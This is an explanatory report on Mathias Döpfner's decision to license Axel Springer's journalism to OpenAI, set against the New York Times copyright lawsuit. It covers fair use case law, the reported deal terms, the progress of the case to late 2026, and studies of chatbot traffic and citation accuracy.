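# Mathias Döpfner's choice to license Axel Springer's journalism to AI companies rather than sue them

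## The agreement and the lawsuit of December 2023

Axel Springer, a Berlin-based publishing company led by chief executive Mathias Döpfner, owns the German tabloid Bild, the German newspaper Welt, and the American news outlets Politico and Business Insider. At the end of 2023 it had more than 18,000 employees and also ran job and property portals, according to the company profile in OpenAI's *Partnership with Axel Springer to deepen beneficial use of AI in journalism* (2023). On 13 December 2023 the company and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced a contract that lets OpenAI use Axel Springer's journalism (the OpenAI agreement). On 27 December The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, for using Times journalism without a contract (the Times case).

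In the summer of 2023, Döpfner told Fortune's editor-in-chief that he wanted his company to be "ahead of the curve" on AI, according to Confino's *Sam Altman's OpenAI agrees to pay German media giant Axel Springer* (2023). He hoped AI would take over rewriting other outlets' stories and free money for investigative reporters. But he did not want AI companies to use his own outlets' stories without paying. Before the agreement, Axel Springer had blocked OpenAI's crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, according to The Decoder's *Axel Springer and OpenAI license agreement is worth "tens of millions"* (2023).

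### Training use, display use and fair use

An AI company can do two quite different things with a newspaper article, and both the contract and the lawsuit cover both of them.

Training use means copying articles to build a language model, the program behind a chatbot. A language model predicts which words are likely to follow a given text. Its predictions depend on a huge set of numbers called parameters, which are set during training. The New York Times Company (2023) describes this process in the complaint that opened its lawsuit. The developer stores copies of the works, passes them through the model repeatedly with some words hidden, and adjusts the parameters to bring its predictions closer to the hidden words. The finished model can run without the articles, but sometimes it has "memorised" a text and will repeat long stretches of it in response to the right prompt.

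Display use happens later, each time somebody asks a question. A model's parameters contain no information about events after its training, so the chatbot's software has to look up today's news. It searches for relevant documents, adds them to the user's question and passes both to the model, which uses them to write an answer. That answer may summarise an article, quote it or link to it. Display use therefore requires daily access to a publisher's site, whereas training on an archive requires the archive only once per model.

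In the United States, whether an AI company needs permission for any of this depends on fair use. Copyright gives the owner of an article the exclusive right to copy it, but fair use allows some copying without the owner's permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it was copied, and the harm to the market for the original. The first factor is more likely to favor the copier if the new use is "transformative", meaning that it serves a different purpose from the original. OpenAI maintained that training was transformative. In December 2023 no American court had yet ruled on fair use for a generative model, so Döpfner and the Times both acted without knowing whether the law required OpenAI to pay anybody.

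### What OpenAI agreed to

The contract is not public, but the joint announcement of 13 December outlines its terms. ChatGPT users worldwide were to receive summaries of selected articles from Politico, Business Insider, Bild and Welt, including paywalled ones. The answers would name the source and link to the full article. OpenAI could also train its models on Axel Springer's content, and it would support the AI products Axel Springer was already building on OpenAI's technology.

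The announcement contains no price, duration, or explicit statement that OpenAI will pay. The closest references to payment are a line that the partnership "explicitly values the publisher's role" and some phrases about new financial opportunities.

Tom Rubin, OpenAI's head of intellectual property and content, told Reuters that the agreement ran for multiple years and was not exclusive (republished by BusinessLIVE, 2023). He said the summaries would start to appear in the first quarter of 2024, and ChatGPT would have access to each article as soon as Axel Springer published it. The training material would include the archive, and OpenAI would pay for it, Reuters reported. Because the agreement was not exclusive, Axel Springer could sell the same articles to Google or any other company with a chatbot. A company spokesperson also told Confino that the agreement had no provisions for AI-written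 articles on Axel Springer's own sites.

The only source for one further term is an unnamed person familiar with the deal, who told Reuters that Axel Springer's content would get a "favourable position" in ChatGPT's results, with the aim of sending traffic and new subscribers to its titles. The announcement does not mention this term, and the phrase could mean a firm rule for ranking sources or just a more visible link. If the source was right, the term may have mattered to Axel Springer almost as much as the fee, because the company gains traffic and subscribers only if people follow the links. It would also mean that a payment contract affected which newspaper ChatGPT's users saw first.

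Döpfner called the partnership "the first of its kind", although the Associated Press, the American news agency, had licensed part of its archive to OpenAI for training in July 2023. The new element was permission to display content; the AP deal, Rubin said, "wasn't about display of content". Axios' *Axel Springer, OpenAI strike "real-time news" deal for ChatGPT* noted that Axel Springer was also the first global publishing group to sign with OpenAI, and that OpenAI had never before set out how ChatGPT would credit publishers in its answers.

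### The reported price

Every published figure for the price goes back to unnamed people, and the figures do not quite match.

Cullen and Davalos, in *OpenAI to pay Axel Springer SE tens of millions to use news*, reported for Bloomberg on the day of the announcement that OpenAI would pay "tens of millions of euros" under a three-year deal. They cited one person with direct knowledge and did not write "per year". Engadget's *OpenAI will pay to train its models on Business Insider and Politico* took the sum to be the total for the three years. According to The Business Standard's *Global news publisher partners with OpenAI in landmark deal allowing news access*, however, the Financial Times reported tens of millions of euros *a year* and quoted a person close to the deal who spoke of an annual "eight-digit" sum. OpenAI might owe about €30 million in total if the first reading is right, but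 would owe at least twice that if the payments are annual.

Two later figures support the lower reading. Achiverai's repost of *Inside the news industry's uneasy negotiations with OpenAI*, a New York Times article from the end of December, gives the value as more than $10 million per year, citing one person familiar with the agreement. Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a tracker on a public-relations trade site, lists about $13 million a year for three years, or about $39 million in all, and credits the technology publication The Information "and other reports". That figure is second-hand and deserves some caution, but it fits every other claim except "tens of millions a year", which may be a loose rendering of "eight-digit". Thirteen million dollars was about €12 million at the time, which is an eight-digit sum, and three years of it come to tens of millions of euros.

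No single number can be exact, because part of the fee seems to vary. The Financial Times described a one-off payment for the archive and a larger annual licence fee for current articles. The New York Times reported a "performance fee" that depends on how much OpenAI uses the content. So OpenAI was apparently paying mostly for a continuing supply of news, and less for the old articles it needed for training.

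The agreement was only partly what Döpfner had wanted. In earlier talks he had proposed that AI companies pay according to how much content they use, much as music streaming services do, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Google and Microsoft negotiate the future of journalism*, which relayed another Financial Times report. He considered an annual fee second best because it would put small regional and local publishers at a disadvantage, and he called for a solution for the whole industry. The deal he signed gave one large company an annual fee, plus a usage component. Estimates during those earlier talks ranged from $5 million to $20 million a year for using a publisher's news in training. If the $13 million figure is right, Axel Springer got an ordinary price by comparison, but it granted display use as well.

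Axel Springer explained its choice at the time by saying it was "taking a more considered approach" than publishers had taken when Google and Facebook arrived and caught them unprepared. Publishers had let those companies share their articles for free, and advertising money had then moved to those companies. Others drew a more cautious lesson from the same years. Andrew Morse, publisher of The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, which was not negotiating with OpenAI, warned in The New York Times' *Inside the News Industry's Uneasy Negotiations With OpenAI* (2023) that careless publishers would "give away the keys to the kingdom".

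### The Times's complaint

The Times had also sought a deal. According to The New York Times Company's complaint, it approached Microsoft and OpenAI in April 2023 to raise its copyright concerns and explore "an amicable resolution" with commercial terms and technical safeguards. It wanted what it called fair value for its content, and pointed out that it already had agreements with Google, Meta and Apple for other products. Eight months of talks produced no agreement. The complaint does not give the sums either side proposed, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI offered the Times less than it paid Axel Springer or the Times asked for more. OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, told Grynbaum and Mac (2023), who covered the suit for the Times, that the conversations had been "moving forward constructively" and that the suit left the company "surprised and disappointed".

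The Times alleged that OpenAI and Microsoft had copied millions of its articles to train the GPT models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI had stopped publishing details of its training data, so the Times relied on older, public material. GPT-3, a model from 2020, was trained partly on Common Crawl, a free copy of much of the web. In a filtered English-language subset of a 2019 Common Crawl snapshot, the Times's website supplied about 100 million tokens (words or parts of words), more than any source except Wikipedia and a database of US patents. The Times also quoted OpenAI's statement that it samples higher-quality datasets more often during training, and concluded that its journalism had been more valuable to OpenAI than most of the web.

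The Times's more striking allegation was that GPT-4, with little prompting, reproduced long passages almost word for word from the paper's 2019 investigation into predatory lending in New York's taxi trade. The investigation had taken 18 months and 600 interviews.

The display-use claims concerned Microsoft's Bing Chat and a ChatGPT feature called Browse with Bing, both of which fetched current web pages. Browse with Bing gave a user all four of the kitchen scales recommended by Wirecutter, the Times's product-review site, along with much of the reasoning behind the choices. Wirecutter depends on commissions from shoppers who click through from its pages to a store, and readers who already have the recommendations have little reason to visit. The Times also complained of false attributions. Bing Chat listed 15 "heart-healthy" foods and attributed the list to a Times article that did not mention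 12 of them.

Much of this was aimed at the fair use defence. The Times argued that using its articles to make a product that competes with them for the same readers is not transformative. On the fourth factor, market harm, it argued that a market for its articles already existed and that OpenAI had used them without paying. The Times's licences for commercial use brought in millions of dollars a year. It cited prices of about ten dollars for a business to photocopy one article and several thousand dollars to post one on a commercial website for a year.

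The complaint has seven counts. Four allege copyright infringement, either by the defendants themselves or by others for whose infringement they are responsible. The other three allege the removal of copyright notices, unfair competition and damage to the Times's trademarks. The Times did not name an exact sum but referred to "billions of dollars in statutory and actual damages". It also asked the court to permanently forbid the alleged conduct and to order the destruction of every model and training set that incorporates its work. In 2025 the court let the case proceed after a motion to dismiss, but the case had not come to trial by late November 2026.

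### What each publisher gave up and kept

Axel Springer had blocked OpenAI's crawlers, but under the agreement it opened its site to them and let ChatGPT summarise articles for people who had not paid to read them. It also licensed its articles for training, which is hard to reverse. A publisher can withhold new articles when a contract ends, but that does not remove the influence of old ones from a model already trained on them. It is not public whether Axel Springer also waived any claim over copying before December 2023, though The Decoder suspected that OpenAI was paying partly for such a waiver. In return, the publisher got an assured income and credit in ChatGPT's answers. It kept the right to sell the same journalism to OpenAI's rivals and, if the three-year term is correct, could negotiate again at the end of 2026.

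The Times kept its claim for past copying and the chance of winning far more than any licence fee. It gave no consent to either use. In return, it gave up whatever OpenAI would have paid in the meantime, took on the costs of litigation, and risked a court finding that training was fair use, which would make that part of the claim worthless. The suit did not by itself stop the copying, and unless a judge ordered otherwise, OpenAI could keep selling the models that the Times wanted destroyed.

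## Whether a contract can settle the principle that AI companies must pay

Döpfner gave his fullest known account of the choice on 24 April 2024, at the INMA World Congress of News Media in London (the London remarks). A delegate asked why he had "made a pact with the devil" and what he thought of the Times case. His answer, which Ponsford (2024), in *Why Axel Springer CEO Mathias Dopfner made ‘pact with the devil’*, reported at length, comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

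- Döpfner fought for 15 years for the copyright reform that the EU passed in 2019.
- Publishers then had no collective bargaining power with which to benefit from it.
- Large language models arrived and put 20 years of work "at least at risk, if not useless".
- Lawsuits and regulatory debate about AI would take another three to five years.
- So it was "smarter to establish the principle as a matter of fact through a deal".

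The principle is that AI companies must pay publishers for using their journalism. "As a matter of fact" seems to mean that if the companies pay in practice, payment becomes normal, whatever the law turns out to require. Döpfner said this reasoning led him to approach Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and that they had a deal within two months.

He did not mean this as a criticism of the Times. It was "okay to do both in parallel", he said, and both routes could contribute to a good outcome. He also thought contracts would not be enough, and told the same audience that copyright "as we know it" would not protect publishers' intellectual property and that they needed a new legal framework. According to Journalism.co.uk's *Axel Springer CEO on OpenAI deal* (2024), he ranked that framework above any short-term money, though he left open whether it should be a copyright law or something else.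 He was therefore making the fairly modest claim that a deal would establish payment sooner than a court could, and that the law would follow.

### What Axel Springer learned from Google

Döpfner's pessimism about legal rights came from experience. The 2019 EU directive lets press publishers authorise or refuse the reuse of their articles by online services for two years after publication, with exceptions for links and "very short extracts". Germany had passed a similar law in 2013, and Axel Springer tried to use it. In October 2014 the company stopped letting Google show snippets (short extracts) from some of its sites for free. It gave in after about two weeks, saying that its traffic from Google's search results had fallen by 40% and from Google News by 80%. Döpfner said that holding out would have driven the company out of the market.

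Axel Springer had a legal right to refuse Google free use of its snippets, but refusing meant losing too many visits. Google needed one publisher's snippets less than the publisher needed Google's readers, and publishers that let Google use their snippets for free stood to gain the visits Axel Springer lost. This is good evidence for the premise about bargaining power but weaker evidence for the conclusion. Axel Springer also negotiated alone with OpenAI, but OpenAI had less leverage than Google. ChatGPT sent publishers few readers in 2023, so Axel Springer risked little by blocking OpenAI's crawlers, and OpenAI wanted current news that its models did not contain.

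Döpfner is willing to sue technology companies. In February 2024, two months before the London remarks, Axel Springer and 31 other media groups sued Google in the Netherlands for about €2.1 billion, alleging that its conduct in the online advertising market had cost them revenue. They could draw on the work of competition authorities, including France's, which had fined Google €220 million in 2021. A publisher suing OpenAI at the end of 2023 had no comparable work to draw on, which may be why Döpfner signed a licensing deal with OpenAI but sued Google.

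### How a private deal can count in someone else's lawsuit

A contract binds only the parties to it. OpenAI's promise to pay Axel Springer doesn't entitle the Times to payment or oblige Google or Meta to pay anyone. It may even make it easier for them not to pay. Kint (2026), in *AI's promise does not justify using any means to build it*, endorsed the news publishers' description of a prisoner's dilemma, in which every AI company benefits if reliable journalism survives, but each has an incentive to take it for free and hope that the others pay enough to sustain it. Kint runs a publishers' trade body, Digital Content Next, and is not neutral, but the reasoning is hard to fault.

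OpenAI can pay Axel Springer for years and still maintain that it never had to. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), a case about a rap parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman", the Supreme Court held that asking for permission does not weigh against fair use, because a fair use needs no permission.

Private deals can still affect people who did not sign them in one way, through the fourth fair use factor, harm to the market for the work. The leading case is *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), in which publishers of scientific journals sued the oil company Texaco because its researchers had photocopied articles. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court whose decisions bind judges in New York, considered lost licence fees as well as lost subscriptions. The Copyright Clearance Center was already selling companies licences to photocopy, so Texaco could have bought permission.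 Its unpaid copying therefore deprived the publishers of income from a working market, which helped to defeat its fair use defence.

The same reasoning applies to AI. If OpenAI pays Axel Springer for articles, there is a market for licensing articles to AI companies, and the Times can argue that OpenAI's failure to pay cost it licensing revenue. This argument gets stronger as publishers sign more deals. On this theory, Döpfner helped the Times by signing, whether or not he meant to, and his remark that licensing and suing could both contribute has some legal basis.

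The standard objection is that the argument is circular. Anyone who sues over unpaid copying has missed out on a fee, so if a missed fee counted as market harm, the fourth factor would always favour the copyright owner. But fair use is supposed to decide whether the copier owed a fee at all. The *Texaco* judges recognised this problem and counted only fees from "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed" markets, which excludes purely hypothetical ones.

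That limit helps less than it might, because the judges in *Texaco* did not regard the photocopying as transformative. The Second Circuit reached the opposite result in a later case, *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006). A publisher had asked for a licence to print small images of concert posters in a history of the Grateful Dead, could not agree on a fee and printed them anyway. The court found that the use was transformative and that an owner cannot keep others out of a transformative market just by starting to sell licences in it. The publisher's willingness to pay did not matter. The failed negotiation looks uncomfortably like the one between the Times and OpenAI.

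In June 2025 two federal judges in California applied similar reasoning to language models. Authors suing Anthropic in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* argued that they had lost licence fees for training, and both judges rejected the argument. OpenAI (2026) quotes both rulings in a motion against book authors who are suing it. The *Bartz* judge wrote that copyright law does not entitle authors to exploit a market for training licences, and the *Kadrey* judge wrote that whether the market exists "is irrelevant", because authors have no legal right to monopolise it. By that standard, deals like Axel Springer's would not make the lost-fees argument valid, however many were signed.

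The *Kadrey* judge left publishers another argument, called market dilution. A model trained on copyrighted works can produce endless competing works, which take sales from the originals even if they copy no sentence. He thought this could defeat fair use given enough evidence, which the authors who sued had not supplied. According to PPC Land, a trade site on digital marketing, the news publishers now quote his suggestion that news may be especially vulnerable. Proving dilution requires evidence of lost sales, not signed licences, so Döpfner's contract does not help publishers prove it.

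The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (May 2025) took a position closer to *Texaco*. It acknowledged the circularity problem but concluded that where licences are available to meet the needs of training, the fourth factor will count against unlicensed use. It said that direct licensing works best for companies with large catalogues of high-quality, easily identified material, such as national news outlets. Where the obstacles to licensing cannot be overcome, it concluded, there is no working market to harm, and the factor may favour the AI company.

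That distinction affects the value of Döpfner's deal as a precedent. In the book authors' case, OpenAI tells the court that its models train on up to tens of trillions of tokens, that any one work is a tiny part of the whole, and that negotiating for each would cost more than the work is worth. This is plausible for a single novel but less so for a newspaper group, given that OpenAI needed only two months to license four outlets and an archive from Axel Springer. But a licensing market for large groups does not necessarily extend to small local publishers, the ones Döpfner had worried about before he signed.

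Sidney Stein, the judge in the Times case, has to follow the Second Circuit's precedents but not the California rulings. Under *Texaco*, existing licences count as evidence of harm if he finds that training is not transformative, but *Bill Graham* makes them almost worthless as evidence if he finds that it is. Deals can therefore strengthen a case that the publishers have mostly won on the first factor, but they are unlikely to win one. So the contract can help to establish a legal duty to pay only if somebody else wins the kind of lawsuit that Döpfner wanted to avoid.

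### Training and display may get different answers

Most of this concerns training use, but Döpfner told the London audience that the deal was "not that much driven by data delivery for training purposes", since that might bring only a short-term gain. He cared more about payment for the delivery of new stories, which is display use.

The law on display use could turn out differently. OpenAI argues in its *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) that its browsing feature reads web pages to extract facts, which nobody owns. It adds that Stein has already held that a text does not infringe an article if the two share only facts and ideas. If that covers most news summaries, Axel Springer has largely been selling OpenAI material it could have used for free, apart from paywalled text and reliable access. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took a different view when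 it asked leave in October 2026 to file a brief supporting neither side. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the foundation considers training likely fair use, but not fetching pages and reproducing them in answers, which it thinks likely is not. A ruling along those lines would suit Döpfner, because licences for display would then count as a real market, and his was the first that OpenAI is known to have signed with a news publisher.

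OpenAI announced in March 2023 how websites could refuse its browsing agent. Its fallback argument is that publishers who did not do so gave it an implied licence. The Times took nearly a year to block the agent. If Stein accepts this argument, use is free by default and only publishers who have put up a block can ask for money. According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), the publishers reply that copyright is not an "opt out" system and that they had objected through their terms of use, their blocks and the lawsuits themselves.

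### Who cites the Axel Springer deal

Copyright owners have cited the agreement in court at least once, though not in the Times case. In November 2025 the News/Media Alliance (2025), which represents more than 2,200 American publishers, filed a brief in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, an appeal about a legal research tool that a start-up had trained on another company's case summaries. To show that AI companies do pay for content, the brief cites many press reports on licensing, including a December 2023 Financial Times article whose headline called Axel Springer's deal a "new template" for the media's dealings with big technology companies. By the Alliance's count, copyright owners had signed more than 100 such licences.

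In the litigation against OpenAI, the deal is harder to find, partly because the parties have redacted much of what they say about licensing. The Authors Guild (2026) and its fellow plaintiffs in the book authors' case rely heavily on *Texaco* in their brief. They count more than 120 publicly disclosed licences and put the industry's spending on book licences and compensation at well over $1 billion, but the public text of that argument does not name Axel Springer. In a footnote to its own motion, OpenAI predicts that the plaintiffs will invoke "certain commercial partnerships" and says that these change nothing.

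Outside court, OpenAI uses the agreement as evidence of its goodwill. *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* lists Axel Springer among OpenAI's 2023 partners to show that the company supports a healthy news ecosystem. Publishers treat the same deal as proof that journalism has a price. Axel Springer agreed to call it a "partnership", which suits OpenAI's reading better, and the joint announcement never said outright that OpenAI would pay. If Döpfner wanted to establish the principle that AI companies must pay, he might have done better to insist that the announcement state it.

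### Three years in court

Döpfner's forecast of three to five years is the easiest of his premises to check. OpenAI moved to dismiss the Times case in February 2024, and Stein issued his opinion on 4 April 2025, more than 15 months after the Times had filed. According to Loeb & Loeb's *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp* (2025), the claims of direct and contributory copyright infringement and of trademark dilution could proceed, while those over unfair competition and removed copyright notices failed. The court also consolidated the case in 2025 with similar suits by other publishers and by authors. In 2026 publishers were again pressing a version of the claims over removed copyright notices.

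The parties then spent more than a year fighting over evidence. The Times first asked for 1.4 billion ChatGPT conversations, according to OpenAI, and a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over 20 million anonymised ones in November 2025. The New York Times (2026) was still revising its complaint in June 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July the Times joined 16 other media organisations in asking the court to sanction OpenAI for withholding evidence. In August Stein dismissed some further claims.

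On 4 September 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and the news publishers all moved for summary judgment, asking Stein to decide the main questions before any trial. OpenAI wants a ruling that both training and browsing are fair use. The publishers want Stein to reject that defence and find the defendants liable for copying at several stages, from collecting articles to training models. PPC Land notes that the publishers seek judgment on display use only against Microsoft, because they consider the issue not ready to be decided against OpenAI until the court rules on sanctions. A clear win for the publishers on their motion would therefore leave open how far OpenAI must pay for display use, which Döpfner cared about most.

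That same week the US government filed a brief supporting OpenAI. Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026) described the brief as apparently the government's first in any of the AI training cases, and noted that it is only advisory. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the government wants courts to separate training inside a company from what the chatbot shows the public, and not to treat training alone as infringement. This was bad news for Döpfner's hopes of a new legal framework, at least in the United States. He had said in London two years earlier that politicians sensed the urgency of regulation, but the American administration was now arguing that AI companies generally do not need permission to train.

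The publishers filed their opposition on 23 October, and the motions were still undecided on 2 November. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* reported in September that Stein was expected to rule within months on whether the case, or parts of it, should go to trial in 2027.

Three to five years from the London remarks would be between April 2027 and April 2029. That looks about right for a first answer on fair use but optimistic for a final one, since the losing side will almost certainly appeal. The Authors Guild sued Google in 2005 for scanning books, and the Second Circuit ruled in 2015. Some AI cases have moved much faster. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* sued Anthropic in August 2024, and by September 2025 the company had agreed to pay $1.5 billion. But the judge had already held that training on books was fair use, and the settlement concerned pirated copies, so it did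 not establish that AI companies must pay for training.

Döpfner got his money in two months, and he was right that no court would act that fast. But if the reported term is correct, the contract ends in December 2026. Unless Stein rules first, the two companies will have to negotiate any renewal without knowing whether OpenAI needs a licence. Organisations that represent publishers and authors expect a ruling against them to weaken the custom of paying. When four of them backed music publishers in a case against Anthropic, their leaders said in a statement quoted by Publishers Weekly (2026) that licensing partnerships "will not be fully realized" if courts accept sweeping fair use arguments.

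## Whether payment protects publishers from being bypassed

A fee from OpenAI is of limited use to a publisher if ChatGPT also takes its readers. In the London remarks, Döpfner said that when he first got a "stunningly good answer" from ChatGPT, he realised that such "answering machines" could either "completely destroy media as we know it" or bring a new beginning. He warned that language models could bypass the media altogether by quickly giving people the answers they want in the language they prefer, so that readers would get the news without visiting the publisher that reported it. According to Ponsford, Döpfner also thought the models' strengths far outweighed their well-publicised weaknesses, so publishers could not count on chatbots' mistakes to bring readers back.

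That fear helps explain why he ranked payment for display use above payment for training, which might bring only a short-term gain. If readers move from news sites to chatbots, the chatbots will still need each day's reporting, so publishers can keep charging for its display.

Döpfner also thought AI companies would pay out of self-interest. In June 2023 he told Fortune's editor-in-chief that the big platforms had an "almost egoistic interest" in keeping publishers in business (Shin, 2023, *Media mogul Mathias Döpfner plans to ‘be ahead of the curve’*). He said they needed what publishers produce and expected trouble with politicians if they ruined the press.

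### What a display fee can make up for

A chatbot can harm a publisher by copying its archive, replacing visits to its site, and weakening its direct relationship with readers. The reported one-off payment to Axel Springer covers the archive and does not depend on whether people keep visiting Welt or Bild.

A display fee is best suited to covering lost visits. Someone who gets the answer in ChatGPT does not open the article, so the publisher shows fewer advertisements and has fewer chances to sell a subscription. How much of this loss the fee covers depends on how the parties calculate it. A flat annual fee stays the same however many visits ChatGPT replaces, while a fee per use rises as more people get their news from the chatbot. The OpenAI agreement reportedly includes both, but in unknown proportions, so outsiders cannot tell how well it protects Axel Springer.

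The direct relationship with readers is much harder to price. A publisher with one knows who its readers are and can reach them without anyone's permission. If Welt's readers get used to finding its reporting in ChatGPT, OpenAI has that relationship instead, and can switch to another newspaper when the contract ends. The agreement may speed up this shift, because ChatGPT's summaries cover paywalled articles too.

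A contract can charge for readers lost to a chatbot, whereas a lawsuit might not recover anything for them. OpenAI argues in its motion that losing readers to a chatbot's summary of the facts is not a harm that copyright law recognises. It relies on *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), in which the Second Circuit considered whether short extracts from scanned books could reduce authors' sales. The judges accepted that they sometimes would, but held that such losses would generally occur because the reader only needed a fact, which copyright does not protect. If Judge Stein applies this reasoning to ChatGPT, a publisher could prove that it lost readers to the chatbot and still win nothing for that loss, provided the answers gave only facts in new words.

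### How many visits chatbots take

The strongest evidence of bypass comes from inside the companies the Times is suing. A memorandum by the publishers, unsealed on 17 September 2026, quotes Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, as writing that publishers faced an "existential threat" from AI products. Katz (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an ‘Existential Threat’* that Turley called the products "largely substitutive" and expected them to become more so as they improved. A Microsoft executive described a "doom loop" that would hurt the web and the performance of the companies' own models. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that chatbots directly give people information they once had to go to the source to get.

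Turley and Nadella had no obvious reason to exaggerate the harm, so their statements deserve some weight. But the statements are opinions rather than measurements, and the publishers' lawyers picked the quotations. Judging by the "doom loop" remark, at least one person at Microsoft saw that AI companies depend on a healthy web, as Döpfner's theory of self-interest predicted, but this did not lead Microsoft or OpenAI to reach terms with the Times.

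The memorandum also includes Microsoft's comparison of click-through rates, the share of displayed links that people click, in its Bing search engine and its Copilot chatbot. *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) reports that the rates for the websites of the Times and the Daily News group were 83% to 93% lower in Copilot. At those rates, a number of links that would bring a newspaper 100 visits from Bing would bring between 7 and 17 from Copilot. Microsoft recorded these figures internally, so the publishers did not pay for them. The figures do not show how many visits the newspapers lost in total, since people may ask Copilot questions they would never have typed into Bing. They also concern Copilot, which has far fewer users than ChatGPT.

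By contrast, Avi Goldfarb, an economist hired by OpenAI, used data on individual people to estimate how starting to use ChatGPT affected their visits to the plaintiffs' websites. He found no effect. For two smaller plaintiffs, the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept, he had too little individual data, so he analysed the sites' overall traffic and again found no effect. OpenAI says the publishers' experts criticised his work but produced no empirical analysis of their own showing that ChatGPT had reduced traffic. The publishers reply that a defendant who claims fair use has to prove there was no harm, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. Their traffic evidence is mostly blacked out in the public version.

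OpenAI also points to the plaintiffs' finances. The Times passed its goal of 12 million subscribers in 2025, and OpenAI says the Times is on pace for 15 million by the end of 2027. A strong news company can therefore grow while ChatGPT grows, but the Times might have grown faster without it. The Times also sells games, recipes and product reviews, so its success is weak evidence about publishers that depend on advertising and search. Ziff Davis, which owns CNET and PCMag and is also suing OpenAI, increased its revenue by 3.5% in 2025, but in August 2026 it wrote down the value of its health sites by $54.8 million as their advertising revenue fell.

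Microsoft's figures and Goldfarb's result could both be right, though they seem to conflict. Microsoft measured what happens when a newspaper's link appears in a chatbot's answer, while Goldfarb measured ChatGPT's effect on all of a person's visits to a site. If people rarely ask ChatGPT about the news, it could replace nearly every visit on those occasions and still barely change the total. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) describes the share of people who get news directly from chatbots as small but growing. It also cites a survey in six countries in which weekly use of generative AI for any purpose rose from 18% to 34% between 2024 and 2025. If this explanation is right, bypass by ChatGPT had not yet hurt the plaintiffs much, and Microsoft's figures suggest what Döpfner could expect if more people get their news from chatbots.

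Search traffic to news sites fell by a third in one year, according to Reuters Institute figures in the Irish Examiner's *Publishers fear chatbots and AI search summaries mean another drop in traffic*. Not all of that is due to AI, but PPC Land cites a randomised study in which AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results, reduced clicks to publishers by 39.8%. Because the study was randomised, it is better evidence of cause and effect than either side's traffic figures in the Times case. Payments under the OpenAI agreement depend on what happens in ChatGPT, so they do not rise when Google's summaries keep readers away from Bild or Business Insider.

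### Whether ChatGPT favours the publishers it pays

Payment might also protect Axel Springer if ChatGPT shows its publications more often and sends readers to them. An unnamed source told Reuters that the agreement promised Axel Springer's content a "favourable position". Two German studies have since found a pattern consistent with such a promise.

Researchers at the University of Hamburg and the Leibniz Institute for Media Research collected more than 24,000 answers to news questions over five weeks. They compared ChatGPT's ordinary web interface with its API, the connection through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models. In the web interface, welt.de and bild.de together received about 13% of all references, and welt.de was the most cited source, according to The Decoder. In the API they received 2%, with welt.de ranked 61st and bild.de 158th. *ChatGPT as a news recommender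 system*, the resulting paper, also found more licensed outlets in general in the web interface.

The contract did not necessarily cause the gap. The web interface favoured well-known media in general, and public broadcasters' share was nearly three times as high there as in the API. But the share of the two Axel Springer titles was more than six times as high, so a general preference for well-known media probably does not explain the whole gap. OpenAI has not explained how the two versions choose their sources.

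*The New Gatekeepers*, by the public-relations agency Fink & Fuchs, describes a study in which the German think tank Agora put 675 requests for current news to ChatGPT and four rival systems and analysed 4,811 citations. ChatGPT cited Welt more often than the other nine sources in its top ten combined. Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity cited the public broadcaster site Tagesschau most often, Claude cited ZDFheute and Gemini cited Deutschlandfunk. Agora's researchers suggest that the OpenAI agreement may be one reason for the difference. That seems likely, because the rivals had the same German media to draw on and only ChatGPT's maker is known to have had this contract.

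For *Revealed* (2026), the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, put 100 news queries to four AI tools and analysed more than 2,500 links. The Guardian, which has a licence with OpenAI, appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers but also in 53% of those from Google's Gemini, so the licence may account for very little of its prominence in ChatGPT. The BBC, which blocks AI companies, appeared in none of ChatGPT's answers.

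But refusing access does not stop chatbots from bypassing a publisher. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), an audit of several chatbots, found that GPT-5 cited the BBC in 0.2% of its answers and Grok 4 in 28.5%. The researchers think this probably reflects, at least in part, which companies respect the BBC's block. Most of the models could still answer correctly by relying on other outlets' coverage of the same events. So a publisher that blocks chatbots may lose the credit for a story without keeping the reader, which is an argument for Döpfner's decision to give ChatGPT access for a fee.

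Payment did not guarantee accurate credit. In February 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 publishers and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, according to CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles. Results for licensed publishers varied widely. Time, which had deals with OpenAI and Perplexity, was among the most accurately identified, but ChatGPT recognised only one of ten excerpts from the San Francisco Chronicle, whose owner also had an agreement with OpenAI. The Decoder's *ChatGPT search provides inaccurate sources even for OpenAI partner publishers* reports that an earlier Tow Center test of ChatGPT alone found 153 of 200 citations wrong or partly wrong,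 including citations of partners' articles.

These tests show that in the first year or so of these contracts, publishers could not rely on a licence to get them even a correct link. The tests are limited because few people paste in a paragraph and ask where it came from, the Tow Center ran each query only once, and the products have changed a great deal since early 2025.

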